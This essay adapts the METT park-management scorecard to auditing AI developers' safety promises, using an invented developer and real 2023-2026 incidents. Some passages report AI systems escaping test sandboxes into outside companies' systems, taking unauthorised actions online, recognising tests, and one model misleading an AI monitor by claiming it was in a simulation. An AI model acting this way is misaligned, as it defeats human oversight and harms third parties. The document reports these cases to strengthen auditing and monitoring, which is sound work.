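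If a company has never held back a release, its models may all have passed, or its staff may never have looked closely. Rangers who have never caught a poacher raise the same question, and the way to answer it is to read the patrol log. For an AI company, the equivalent is the test results for each model, with dates, the names of the people who read them and what they decided. A company that has never had to apply its rule can also rehearse it, for example by sending a model it knows is over the limit through the approval process. A successful rehearsal is good evidence that the control is in force, but weaker evidence of enforcement, because the company isn't under pressure from waiting customers or a competitor about to launch.

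Existing reviews of AI companies do not separate these stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates the documents at face value, and warns that this may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done, using 30 yes-or-no questions about the White House commitments. But asking whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats does not show whether the programme has ever caught anybody. They also relied on public documents, which would rarely show breaches because companies have little reason to disclose them.

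An auditor needs a rule for missing evidence. MPAtlas researchers rate a park as implemented if they cannot find evidence of active management. The same rule suits AI promises, as long as the report says "shown to be in force" and does not imply that the company has nothing better. Evidence will be missing much more often for AI promises than for parks. Pike and colleagues found enough information to set a level for all but one implemented zone, a fishing area off Hokkaido in Japan.

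Nobody appears to have published an AI study comparable to that of Horta e Costa and colleagues, showing that companies with better-enforced promises have fewer thefts, less misuse or safer models. Such a study would be harder to do for companies than for parks, because there are only a few large developers and they have no equivalent of the unprotected water beside a marine park to serve as a comparison. It would help a little if companies reported, six months after making a commitment, what they had done about it and whether they would have done it anyway, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

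Until such evidence exists, the stages are a sensible way to organise what an auditor knows about a company, but whether they predict harm is untested. Rules seem likely to have more effect when somebody checks compliance, at software companies as well as on fishing boats. How much more is unknown, and the figures of 1.7 and 2.8 don't measure the effect for AI.

### Larkmoor's three promises on the grid

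To rate how strict a promise is, the auditor can use the decision tree's method and ask what harmful things the company could still do while obeying its own rule. The most serious of these sets the level. Protection is full if the rule has no exceptions, high if it has a few narrow ones, light if it has substantial ones, and minimal if it permits most of what it is meant to prevent.

Suppose that an auditor visits Larkmoor, the invented developer, and finds the following.

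Larkmoor has adopted the testable version of its promise about cyber capabilities. The release software will not publish a model without the signature of the chief safety officer, who is responsible for the promise. To check this, the auditor watches an engineer try to publish an unsigned test model and fail. No real model has yet reached the threshold of breaking into three of the ten simulated networks, so the company has never had to hold one back. The promise is in force, and its level is high but not the highest, because up to 50 staff may still use a dangerous model before outside testers have finished.

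**Model weights.** Larkmoor logs every copy of its weights, and two people review the log each week. In March they noticed a download that a contractor could not explain, cancelled his access and tightened the rules for contractors. This is active enforcement, but the policy allows all 400 engineers to copy the weights to their own laptops, so the level of protection is minimal.

**Computing power for safety research.** Larkmoor's chief executive has repeated the promise to give a tenth to safety research in two speeches, but the company has no policy or budget for it and nobody in charge of it. The promise is therefore only announced. The auditor cannot judge the promised level because the company has never said a tenth of what.

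| Level | Announced | Adopted | In force | Actively enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | | | | |
| High | | | Release gate | |
| Light | | | | |
| Minimal | | | | Model weights |
| Not yet assessable | Computing power | | | |

Larkmoor's promise on model weights is in the same position as the humpback whale sanctuary. Reviewers enforce the rule, but the rule lets hundreds of people take the company's most valuable files out of the building. Larkmoor would probably still be proudest of this work, where it has the most staff and records and has caught a contractor breaking the rule.

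The grid also shows what each promise needs next. The promise on weights needs a stricter rule, which is easy to write but will annoy engineers who like to work on their laptops. The promise on computing power needs a definition, a budget and somebody responsible. The release gate mostly needs time and good records. Sullivan-Stack and colleagues report that researchers who assessed parks around Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands also gave advice that varied by park. The huge Mariana Trench monument needed a finished plan and active management, while some small coastal parks that already had active managers needed stricter rules.

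The manual recommends rating a park again every year, and sooner if its management plan changes. A year is too long for Larkmoor, because its release gate depends on a signature check in one piece of software. If engineers replace that software and forget to rebuild the check, the promise drops back to "adopted" the same day. The auditor should repeat the test with an unsigned model before every major release.

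## Which questions on the park scorecard carry over

The grid records how far Larkmoor has got with each promise, but not why the promise on computing power never became a policy or whether Larkmoor would still apply the release gate in a rushed launch. Both depend on staff, money and routine. Parks check these with a standard form, the Management Effectiveness Tracking Tool (METT), and many of its questions would make sense in a software company.

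### How METT works

METT began because two donors, the World Bank and WWF, wanted to know whether their own programme was working. In 1999 their alliance set a target of bringing 50 million hectares of highly threatened forest parks under effective management by 2005. Stolton, Dudley and colleagues (2019) recall in *Lessons learned from 18 years of implementing the Management Effectiveness Tracking Tool* that the alliance needed a form that park staff could complete fairly quickly, that non-specialists could understand, and that gave consistent results from year to year.

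The first version of METT appeared in 2002. A 2005 revision improved the list of threats, and a 2007 revision made the form suitable for places other than forests, such as wetlands and seas. *METT-4* (Stolton, Hockings and Dudley, 2020) explains the current version, a spreadsheet with 38 questions instead of 30. Some of the added questions come from splitting old ones in two, and others cover new subjects such as climate change. Managers have used METT in more than 2,500 protected areas in at least 127 countries, partly because the Global Environment Facility, a large international funder, requires it for every protected-area project it pays for.

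The form in *Management Effectiveness Tracking Tool* (Stolton, Hockings and colleagues, 2007) is the easiest to adapt because it is short and self-contained. It opens with a data sheet on the park's size, staff, annual budget, main natural values and two most important objectives. It then lists possible threats under 12 headings, from housing to climate change. Assessors mark each threat as high, medium, low or absent, where "high" means that it is seriously degrading whatever the park protects.

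Assessors fill in a park's data sheets first because they need them to judge the later answers. Six rangers may be enough for a remote marsh but far too few for a park with elephant poachers. An AI developer's data sheet would list its models, its safety staff, their computing budget and the harms it is trying to prevent.

The main part of the form has 30 questions, each with four written answers scored from 0 to 3. The question on law enforcement, for example, is whether staff can enforce the park's rules. A park scores 0 if its staff have no effective way to enforce them, and 1 if there are serious gaps in their skills or resources, such as no money for patrols or no backing from their superiors. It scores 2 if their skills and resources are acceptable but incomplete, and 3 if they are excellent.

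Many other park questionnaires offer only "low", "medium" and "high" as answers, which different assessors interpret differently. METT's designers wrote out the answers in full to reduce this problem, but assessors can still disagree about what "acceptable" and "excellent" mean. In the *METT Handbook* (Stolton and Dudley, 2016), two of the designers concede that "a couple of dozen simple questions are not actually that simple at all" and recommend adding local guidance on what each answer means. Park staff and outside specialists in Bhutan did this in workshops and produced a version of the form that showed every change and addition.

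Each answer has a space beside it for evidence and another for next steps. Users often neglect these and concentrate on the score. This is a mistake, according to the handbook, because the next steps list what the managers need to fix. In METT-4 the evidence box is compulsory. Larkmoor's might read: "Release software refused an unsigned test model on 4 June; auditor watched." Next year's auditor could repeat that test, but could do very little with only a score of 2.

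METT-4 also lets assessors mark a question as irrelevant if they explain why, but not merely because the park lacks the item being assessed. For example, a park without a management plan scores 0 for planning. AI auditors should keep this rule, because a company with no safety budget has an obvious incentive to call the budget question irrelevant.

### One park or many

METT's designers meant it to track one park over time. According to the 2007 form, it should not be used as an independent assessment, and differences in needs and resources severely limit comparisons between parks. A staffing score of 2 may describe very different situations in Namibia and Poland.

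Ervin (2003), *Rapid Assessment and Prioritization of Protected Area Management (RAPPAM)*, sets out another WWF method for comparisons, which assesses all the protected areas in a country or region together, preferably in workshops where managers, policymakers and others go through the results. It is meant to find weaknesses that many parks share and decide which need attention soonest. In Ervin (2003), *Rapid Assessment of Protected Area Management Effectiveness in Four Countries*, the results from Bhutan, China, Russia and South Africa pointed to five threats that called for a concerted policy response: poaching, alien plants, tourism, logging and encroachment.

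The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies is closer to RAPPAM in purpose. A government deciding where to send inspectors would want something similar. But someone who wants to know whether Larkmoor is keeping its promises better than it did last year needs a form like METT, with the same questions and definitions in both years.

### Four groups of questions

In *A global analysis of management capacity and ecological outcomes*, a study of animal populations in parks, Geldmann, Coad and colleagues sorted 22 of the scorecard's 30 questions into four groups. They drew on IUCN's framework and on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources.

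| Group | Park questions | What it covers at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | Legal status, objectives, design, boundary, management plan, work plan | Whether the company has decided what to prevent and how |
| Capacity and resources | Staff numbers, training, current budget, security of budget, budget management, equipment, maintenance | Whether the people doing the work have what they need |
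| Monitoring and enforcement | Regulations, law enforcement, resource inventory, research, monitoring and evaluation | Whether anyone applies the rules and checks the results |
| Decision-making | Education, commercial and official neighbours, Indigenous people, local communities | Whether people outside management can influence it |

Geldmann and colleagues left out questions that they could not reasonably expect to affect wildlife. Among the remaining groups of questions, they found a link with population trends only for capacity and resources. The groups are useful to an auditor even without that result, because a company can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a developer might have a detailed framework but only three overworked testers, or forty testers but no agreed rules.

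The four groups leave out a useful METT question, which is whether "protection systems", such as patrols and permits, actually control who enters and what they take. The 2007 form has this question as well as one on whether rangers have the means to enforce the rules. METT-4 puts the two next to each other, and its guidance illustrates the difference with well-trained, well-equipped rangers who are outmanoeuvred by better-resourced poaching gangs. Those rangers would score well for capacity and badly for results. AI developers also face determined opponents, so the question on protection systems belongs in the enforcement group.

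### Which questions to keep

The table covers 15 of the questions in the 2007 form. "Keep" means that the question needs little more than a change of nouns.

| Park question | Verdict | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Keep | Do written rules cover the dangerous uses of every model? |
| Law enforcement | Keep | Do the staff who apply the rules have the skills, access and authority to stop a release? |
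| Protection systems | Keep | Do the safeguards stop the things they are there to stop? |
| Objectives | Keep | Has the company named the harms it wants to prevent, and does it manage its work accordingly? |
| Work plan | Keep | Is there a dated plan for safety work, and how much of it has the company done? |
| Staff numbers | Keep | Are there enough people for the tests and reviews the company has promised? |
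| Training | Keep | Do those people have the skills the work needs? |
| Current budget | Keep | Do money and computing power cover the planned work? |
| Security of budget | Keep | Can the team rely on having them next year? |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Keep | Does the company check its safeguards and change them when they fail? |
| Boundary | Translate | Is there a list of the models and uses that each rule covers, and who knows it? |
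| State and commercial neighbours | Translate | Can users and other companies that a model might harm report problems and get a response? |
| Local communities | Translate | Can ordinary staff raise concerns safely, and do people affected by the models influence decisions? |
| Visitor facilities | Drop | – |
| Fees | Drop | – |

The question about training works better in its METT-4 form, which is about whether people have the knowledge and skills they need. Course attendance doesn't establish this, because a company can hire an experienced security tester who has never taken one of its courses, and a whole department can take a course that teaches them nothing useful.

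The question about protection systems needs one change for AI. The auditor should leave the score blank until outsiders have attacked the developer's safeguards or the company has paid somebody to do so. The METT-4 guidance lets assessors give the top answer to a park that faces no poaching, encroachment or similar pressure. Under that rule, a developer whose models nobody wanted to steal would get full marks for untested safeguards.

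METT gives a park 0 if neither its managers nor villagers know where its boundary runs, 1 if only the managers know, 2 if both know but nobody has marked it properly, and 3 if signs or other markers show it. For a developer, the equivalent of the boundary is a list of the models and uses its commitment covers. Larkmoor would score 0 if its engineers could not say whether the release gate applied to a smaller version of an existing model. It would score 1 if they knew but customers did not, and 3 if the list was public and the release software checked each model against it.

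METT's question on neighbours, which concerns contact and cooperation, also applies to AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and models. Hugging Face was like a farmer beside a park whose elephants have broken through the fence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes the breach as one of the two events behind a pause in some of OpenAI's training. A developer should be able to show whom another company could call, at any hour, about such a breach.

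Staff, like local residents, see what happens every day without being in charge of it, but they are a good source only if they can speak freely. In 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, as Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had been unaware of the provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was changing the paperwork. An auditor should ask to see the current agreements and the policy on raising concerns.

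The question on visitor facilities can be dropped, since customers' comfort has little to do with whether a company keeps its safety promises. The question on fees is about whether entry charges help pay for the park, and the budget questions already cover a developer's funding.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Asking about budgets can reveal early that a promise is failing. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this research over four years. Compute is the computing power needed to train and test models.

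OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

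Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Most said it worsened after November 2023, when Superalignment's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start. But they agreed that there was a shortfall, and Leike's public account supports them. The evidence that the team got much less than a fifth is strong, although no published accounts show the exact figure.

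It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources gave three possible readings. For each one, the table shows how much the team would have been due each year, as a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The figures for the last reading are based on an assumed 2% in each of the first three years.

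| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

If the team had received 2% in its first year, it would have had a tenth of what it was due on the most generous reading and been exactly on schedule on the least generous one. The words "secured to date" also fixed the total at its 2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold by the fourth year, a fifth of the original amount would have been 2% of what the company then had. OpenAI could also argue that it made the promise to a line of research rather than to one team, so alignment research elsewhere in the company would count.

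METT's budget questions avoid much of this argument because they compare the budget with the work. The METT-4 guidance says that almost every park will consider itself underfunded, so assessors should ask whether the money covers the management plan, not whether more would be useful. If Kahn's sources are right, Superalignment would have scored 1 for its current budget, since it managed some research but had to give up more ambitious projects. It would have scored 0 or 1 for security of budget, because its computing power could be revised every three months and, after November 2023, the team no longer had a leader with enough influence to argue for its share. An auditor who asked the team these questions that winter could have found the problem months before the resignations made it public.

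The team's staff went to other parts of the company. OpenAI said it had folded them into its wider research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Holmes saw some merit in the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. The reorganisation also complicates the question on staff numbers. About 25 people were still on the team when it closed, and moving them to other departments would not by itself have changed the number of safety researchers on the payroll, so the auditor has to ask what they work on now.

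Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, and readers could easily confuse it with the original promise. After the Hugging Face breach and an unreleased model's strong results in tests of its hacking skills, OpenAI stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If that work made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add about 5% to the company's total.

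The new spending cannot make up for the shortfall on the 2023 promise, because it goes to monitoring current systems and the promise was for research into controlling future ones. It may be more secure, though, because spending on monitoring rises automatically with the amount of training covered, whereas a research team has to ask for its share again every quarter.

Outsiders may also find it easier to check such things now. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, and employees were the ones who knew about the missing computing power in 2023. The original four-year promise ends in July 2027, which would be a natural time for OpenAI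 to publish what it spent.

### Three questions with answers for an AI developer

The table gives rewritten answers to three of the questions worth keeping. They replace METT's "acceptable" and "adequate" with things an auditor can look for.

| Score | Law enforcement: can staff apply the safety rules? | Current budget: do resources cover the promised work? | Monitoring: does the company check its safeguards? |
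|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has the job of applying them. | The company has set aside no staff, money or computing power. | Nobody tests them after release. |
| 1 | Somebody has the job but lacks something essential, such as access to test results or the authority to delay a release. | It has set some aside, but too little to carry out the tests it has promised. | Staff test them occasionally, usually after an incident. |
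| 2 | The team can test every model and delay its release, but a senior manager can overrule it without giving reasons. | The promised tests go ahead, but the team has cut or postponed other planned work. | Staff test them on a fixed schedule and record the results, but rarely change anything. |
| 3 | The team has all this, and anyone who overrules it must give written reasons to the board. | The team has completed its work plan for the past year with the resources it received. | Staff do all this, and the records show which safeguards they changed as a result. |

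The auditor should answer the questions separately for each promise. Larkmoor's work on model weights scores 3 for monitoring because its weekly log reviews led to tighter rules for contractors. Its promise of computing power for safety research scores 0 for budget. The release gate scores 2 for enforcement because the software blocks unsigned models, but nobody has shown what would happen if the chief executive told the chief safety officer to sign.

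The wording will still need adjusting, because a small company may have one person who does all the testing and a large one may have several boards. The METT handbook advises adding explanations and extra questions but leaving the original wording alone, so that results stay comparable. The auditor has to change the wording once to fit AI developers, but should then leave it alone for the same reason.

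### Guards, paperwork and consent

Some readers will object that a scorecard like this rewards the wrong things. A park can have good fences, trained guards and a detailed management plan after driving out the people who lived there. An AI developer could likewise score well for secure servers and orderly records even if nobody outside the company had agreed to what it was building.

METT gives only partial credit on most of its paperwork questions if a park doesn't act on its documents. A park scores 1 out of 3 if it has a management plan but doesn't carry it out, and the same if it ignores its objectives or completes few of the activities in its work plan. It can get full marks for documents alone only on the questions about legal status and regulations. A paper park with all its documents in order would therefore get 9 out of 15 points on these five questions, and none for staff, budget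 or enforcement.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. METT has one question on Indigenous people and one on local communities, each worth up to 3 of the 90 points for the main questions. A park that gave neither group any say could still score 84, or 93%, if it got full marks on everything else. The form also has a few bonus points for trust and local support, but they would not change the score much.

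METT's designers are aware of the problem. The METT-4 guidance on local communities says that "mere consultation is rarely sufficient", and a park gets full marks only if residents take part directly in all decisions that concern them. Protected Planet lists separate tools for assessing governance, fairness and the social effects of conservation. Geldmann and colleagues found no link between local involvement and animal numbers, but they suggest that involvement may matter more for goals such as fairness, and note that people are more likely to obey rules they regard as legitimate.

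An AI version of the question could use the same scale. A developer would score 0 if the people affected by its models had no way to influence it, and 1 if it invited comments but could not show that it had used any. It would score 2 if it could show that comments had changed some of its decisions, and 3 if representatives of the affected people took part in every decision that concerned them. A score of 3 is hard even to define for AI. People who live around a forest can meet and choose somebody to speak for them, but a chatbot's users are scattered across the world, and many of the people it affects have never used it.

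The enforcement and budget questions, which cover testers and computing power, would not have revealed a dispute over consent at OpenAI. In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson said that the company had released a voice strikingly like hers after she had refused permission to use her voice. OpenAI denied using it and said it had hired another actress.

The auditor should therefore report the answers on participation separately, so that high marks for security don't hide them. A good result would still show only that a company listens to the people affected by its promises. A well-run park may still be on land that its former residents want back, and likewise a scorecard for keeping promises cannot settle the political question of whether the company should be building such systems at all.

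## What must be added because an AI developer is not a park

METT was designed for agencies that guard a fixed piece of land, mostly against other people. An AI developer also has to guard against its own wish to launch on time, and its models change every few months and can be copied. The scorecard therefore needs extra questions. But software has an advantage over a forest, because it can leave a far more complete record of what happened.

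### Who can block a release

Most park rangers police people from outside their own organisation, but an AI developer polices itself and earns money from the releases that its rules might delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, argues that the record of other industries justifies scepticism about companies "checking their own homework". Parks have a milder version of the problem, since the government that runs a marine park may also license the trawlers in it.

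The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review found weaknesses at three companies. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds did little to constrain releases.

The scorecard already has a question on whether safety staff have the authority to stop a release. The auditor should add a question about whom they report to, including who appoints them, sets their pay, and can dismiss them. A safety officer who reports to the manager in charge of a launch will find it hard to delay it, even if the written policy gives the officer that authority.

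Minutes of past release decisions are useful evidence here, particularly if they record disagreement. Unanimous agreement on every release would give an auditor more questions to ask. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, senior staff had argued on both sides. The disagreement came out in a review that Anthropic had one of its own Claude models write from internal messages and documents, and then published. A developer's own product is not an independent reviewer, but the disagreement is encouraging because it suggests that people inside the company can object.

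The auditor should also record whether anyone has used the existing powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the company's August Risk Report, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* urges the Trust to do so next time. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, did review one section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

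### Reassessing at each release

A park can usually wait a year or more for its next assessment. Anthropic released new models three times in ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes their tests and risks, is dated 1 September. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September and reports that the new model matched or beat the other two on many tests. The next versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November. An auditor who took a month to assess Mythos 5.1 would have published after Opus 5.5 went on sale.

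Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as governance can wait for a periodic review, but a new release or a serious incident should trigger a new review.

A change of safeguards should also count as a trigger, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two versions are like two zones in a marine park, and each needs its own rating.

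| Event | Example from 2026 | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Opus 5.5 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and any safeguards the results call for |
| Changed safeguards | Fable 5.1's filters let every user look for security flaws in source code. | What a user can now do while obeying the rules |
| New version with fewer safeguards | Mythos 5.2 | Who can get it, and how the company vets them |
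| Incident | Anthropic raised its risk estimate after its models misbehaved in hacking tests. | The safeguards that should have prevented it, and earlier ratings that relied on them |
| Reworded threshold | Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research | Whether earlier test results would still trigger the same duties |

Repeating the whole audit each time would be impractical. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to examine only its ability to do AI research. Three exercises of that length would have filled six of the ten weeks. The auditor should recheck only what the event affects, and leave questions about budgets and training to an annual review.

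Speed also makes it easy to test one version and release another. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day the model was released, but the findings dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. METR discloses this and refers readers to a broader assessment it finished later. Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, so the auditor should ask whether the outsiders tested the released version.

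The company can settle this simply by recording a hash of each version, a short string of characters calculated from the model's files. If anyone alters the files, the hash changes. If the tested and released versions have different hashes, the company should list what it changed, and the testers should repeat their most important tests on the released version.

### Use inside the company and by others

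A park stays in one place, though its wildlife may cross the boundary, whereas a model can do harm before its official release, under another company's control, or after strangers have copied it.

A promise that covers only releases would not apply to Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic disclosed in its August report and did not plan to release. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to thezvi. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

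Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on reviewing models before internal use and on monitoring that use. The auditor should ask every developer which unreleased models its staff use, how those models were tested beforehand, and whether the usual safeguards are switched on. Outsiders can check some of the answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning.

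A safeguard can also fail at another organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models in this way.

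Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. A developer therefore needs a list of everyone outside the company who can use a model early or with reduced safeguards, including testers, contractors and favoured customers.

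Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a product on another's model. The auditor has to find out who runs the misuse filter, who sees the reports of abuse, and who can cut off a customer. Because the White House commitments were the same for companies with very different roles, Wang and colleagues recommend aiming each commitment at a particular company or layer of the supply chain. An auditor can likewise consider a company's role when deciding which questions are irrelevant to it. For example, a company that only resells a model may have no weights to guard, but questions about monitoring customers still apply.

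Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's control over it. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and train it further, which may remove its safeguards. The developer can withdraw its own copy but not the others, so a promise to fix problems after release offers little protection. For these models, the auditor should insist on seeing test results before the developer publishes the weights, including tests of whether further training can remove the safeguards.

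### Models that suspect a test

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports more signs that the model recognised tests than the company had found in earlier models. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work. The auditor should ask whether the company has measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, and should compare test results with records of real use. Some of those records are becoming public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

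### Scoring the added questions

Four of the additions fit METT's 0-to-3 format. In the last column, "special access" means access before release or with reduced safeguards.

| Score | Whom do the people who can block a release answer to? | Did the tests cover the released version? | What happens before staff use a new model? | Does the company control special access by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
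| 0 | Nobody can block one. | Nobody recorded which version the testers had. | Nothing; staff use it untested. | It has no list of who has such access. |
| 1 | The manager responsible for the launch | They covered an earlier version, and the company has not listed the changes. | Testing starts, but finishes after wide internal use has begun. | It has a list but sets no conditions. |
| 2 | The chief executive, with a right to take objections to the board | They covered an earlier version, and the company has listed the changes. | Testing finishes first, but nobody monitors the use. | It sets conditions but relies on the outsiders to report breaches. |
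| 3 | Board members who gain nothing from the launch | They covered the released version, or testers repeated the main tests on it. | Testing finishes first, and the company monitors the use. | It checks that the outsiders meet the conditions. |

Few companies are likely to score 3 on the first question, because directors often own shares. Larkmoor scores 2, because its chief safety officer reports to the chief executive but is allowed to write to the board. It scores 0 for special access, because its sales team has given three large customers a version of the coding assistant with the misuse filter turned off, and the safety team learned of this from the auditor.

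### Applying a rule to every request

A developer can pass every request through the same filter at all times, whereas a ranger service with two boats cannot watch a whole reef. This is a large advantage if the filter is on every route to the model.

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and held roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have flagged suspicious requests for review. An outsider who tested the public chatbot during those 11 months would have found the filters working and had no reason to suspect a gap.

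Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could check them for misuse afterwards. A Claude model screened every message the contractors and staff had sent and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had overlooked these platforms, and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

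An auditor can test for such gaps directly. The developer lists every route to its models, including the public website, staff tools, contractors' platforms and partners' systems. The auditor then tests each route by sending a harmless request designed to trigger the filter, and checks that the request is blocked and logged. At Anthropic, this would probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon, if someone had listed the contractors' platforms.

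### Searching the logs

A developer can log every request, answer and action a model takes and search the logs months later, whereas most of what happens in a park leaves no record. The analysis of the hacking tests shows how useful such searches are and how easily they can miss things.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for an investigation by METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

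thezvi makes the obvious criticism, which is that Anthropic noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A log that nobody reads does not stop anything, and a clean search result is reassuring only if the search works. The auditor can test it by hiding known examples among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. The result has a margin of error. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all *n* planted examples is (1 − *m*)^*n*. For 100 examples and a miss rate of 3%:

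0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

Even a search that finds all 100 planted examples could plausibly miss up to about 3% of similar cases. It could miss more of the real cases if they are better hidden than the planted ones.

The logs also have to include what the model did, not only its explanation. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitoring tools on the old transcripts, one type missed the most serious incident. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also an AI system, treated this as true. A record of network connections would have shown that it was false.

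### Repeating a test

A park can't rerun a patrol under different conditions to see whether poachers would still have got through, but an AI developer can do something close to this with a model. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded incidents, changed the evidence they saw, and watched what they did next. They also built a simulated version of the most serious incident and ran it on several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

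A model can behave differently each time it is given the same test, so one run proves little. If a model takes a harmful action in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing none in five runs is 0.7^5, or about 17%. After 20 runs it is below 0.1%. The auditor should ask for the number of runs as well as the result, and be wary of a company that reports only one passing run. Detecting harms that occur once in a million requests requires other methods.

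To let an outsider repeat a test, the company has to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and settings, and a record of which safeguards were on. It also has to let the outsider choose some of the tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR its own scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR ran a small number of tests itself. That is useful, but the 212 scores are still the developer's evidence. If an outsider reran even a few of those benchmarks, picked at random, the results would show how far to trust the other scores.

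Keeping all this is a burden, and logs of customers' conversations raise privacy concerns. A company can reduce these concerns by restricting who may open the logs and letting the auditor search them on the company's own machines without taking copies. It should also record every deletion or alteration, since the staff who maintain the logs may have something to hide.

The promise to keep logs also needs a stated period. Larkmoor deletes its logs after 90 days to save on storage. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and Larkmoor's schedule would have deleted the transcript by the end of April.

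## Turning the answers into a score

These questions give the auditor a page of answers about each of Larkmoor's promises, but most readers will want one number. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide how much each question counts, how to treat blanks, and whether a good answer can make up for a bad one. The same answers can pass or fail depending on those decisions.

### METT's percentage

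METT adds up a park's points and divides them by the most it could have scored:

score = points scored ÷ maximum points for the relevant questions × 100

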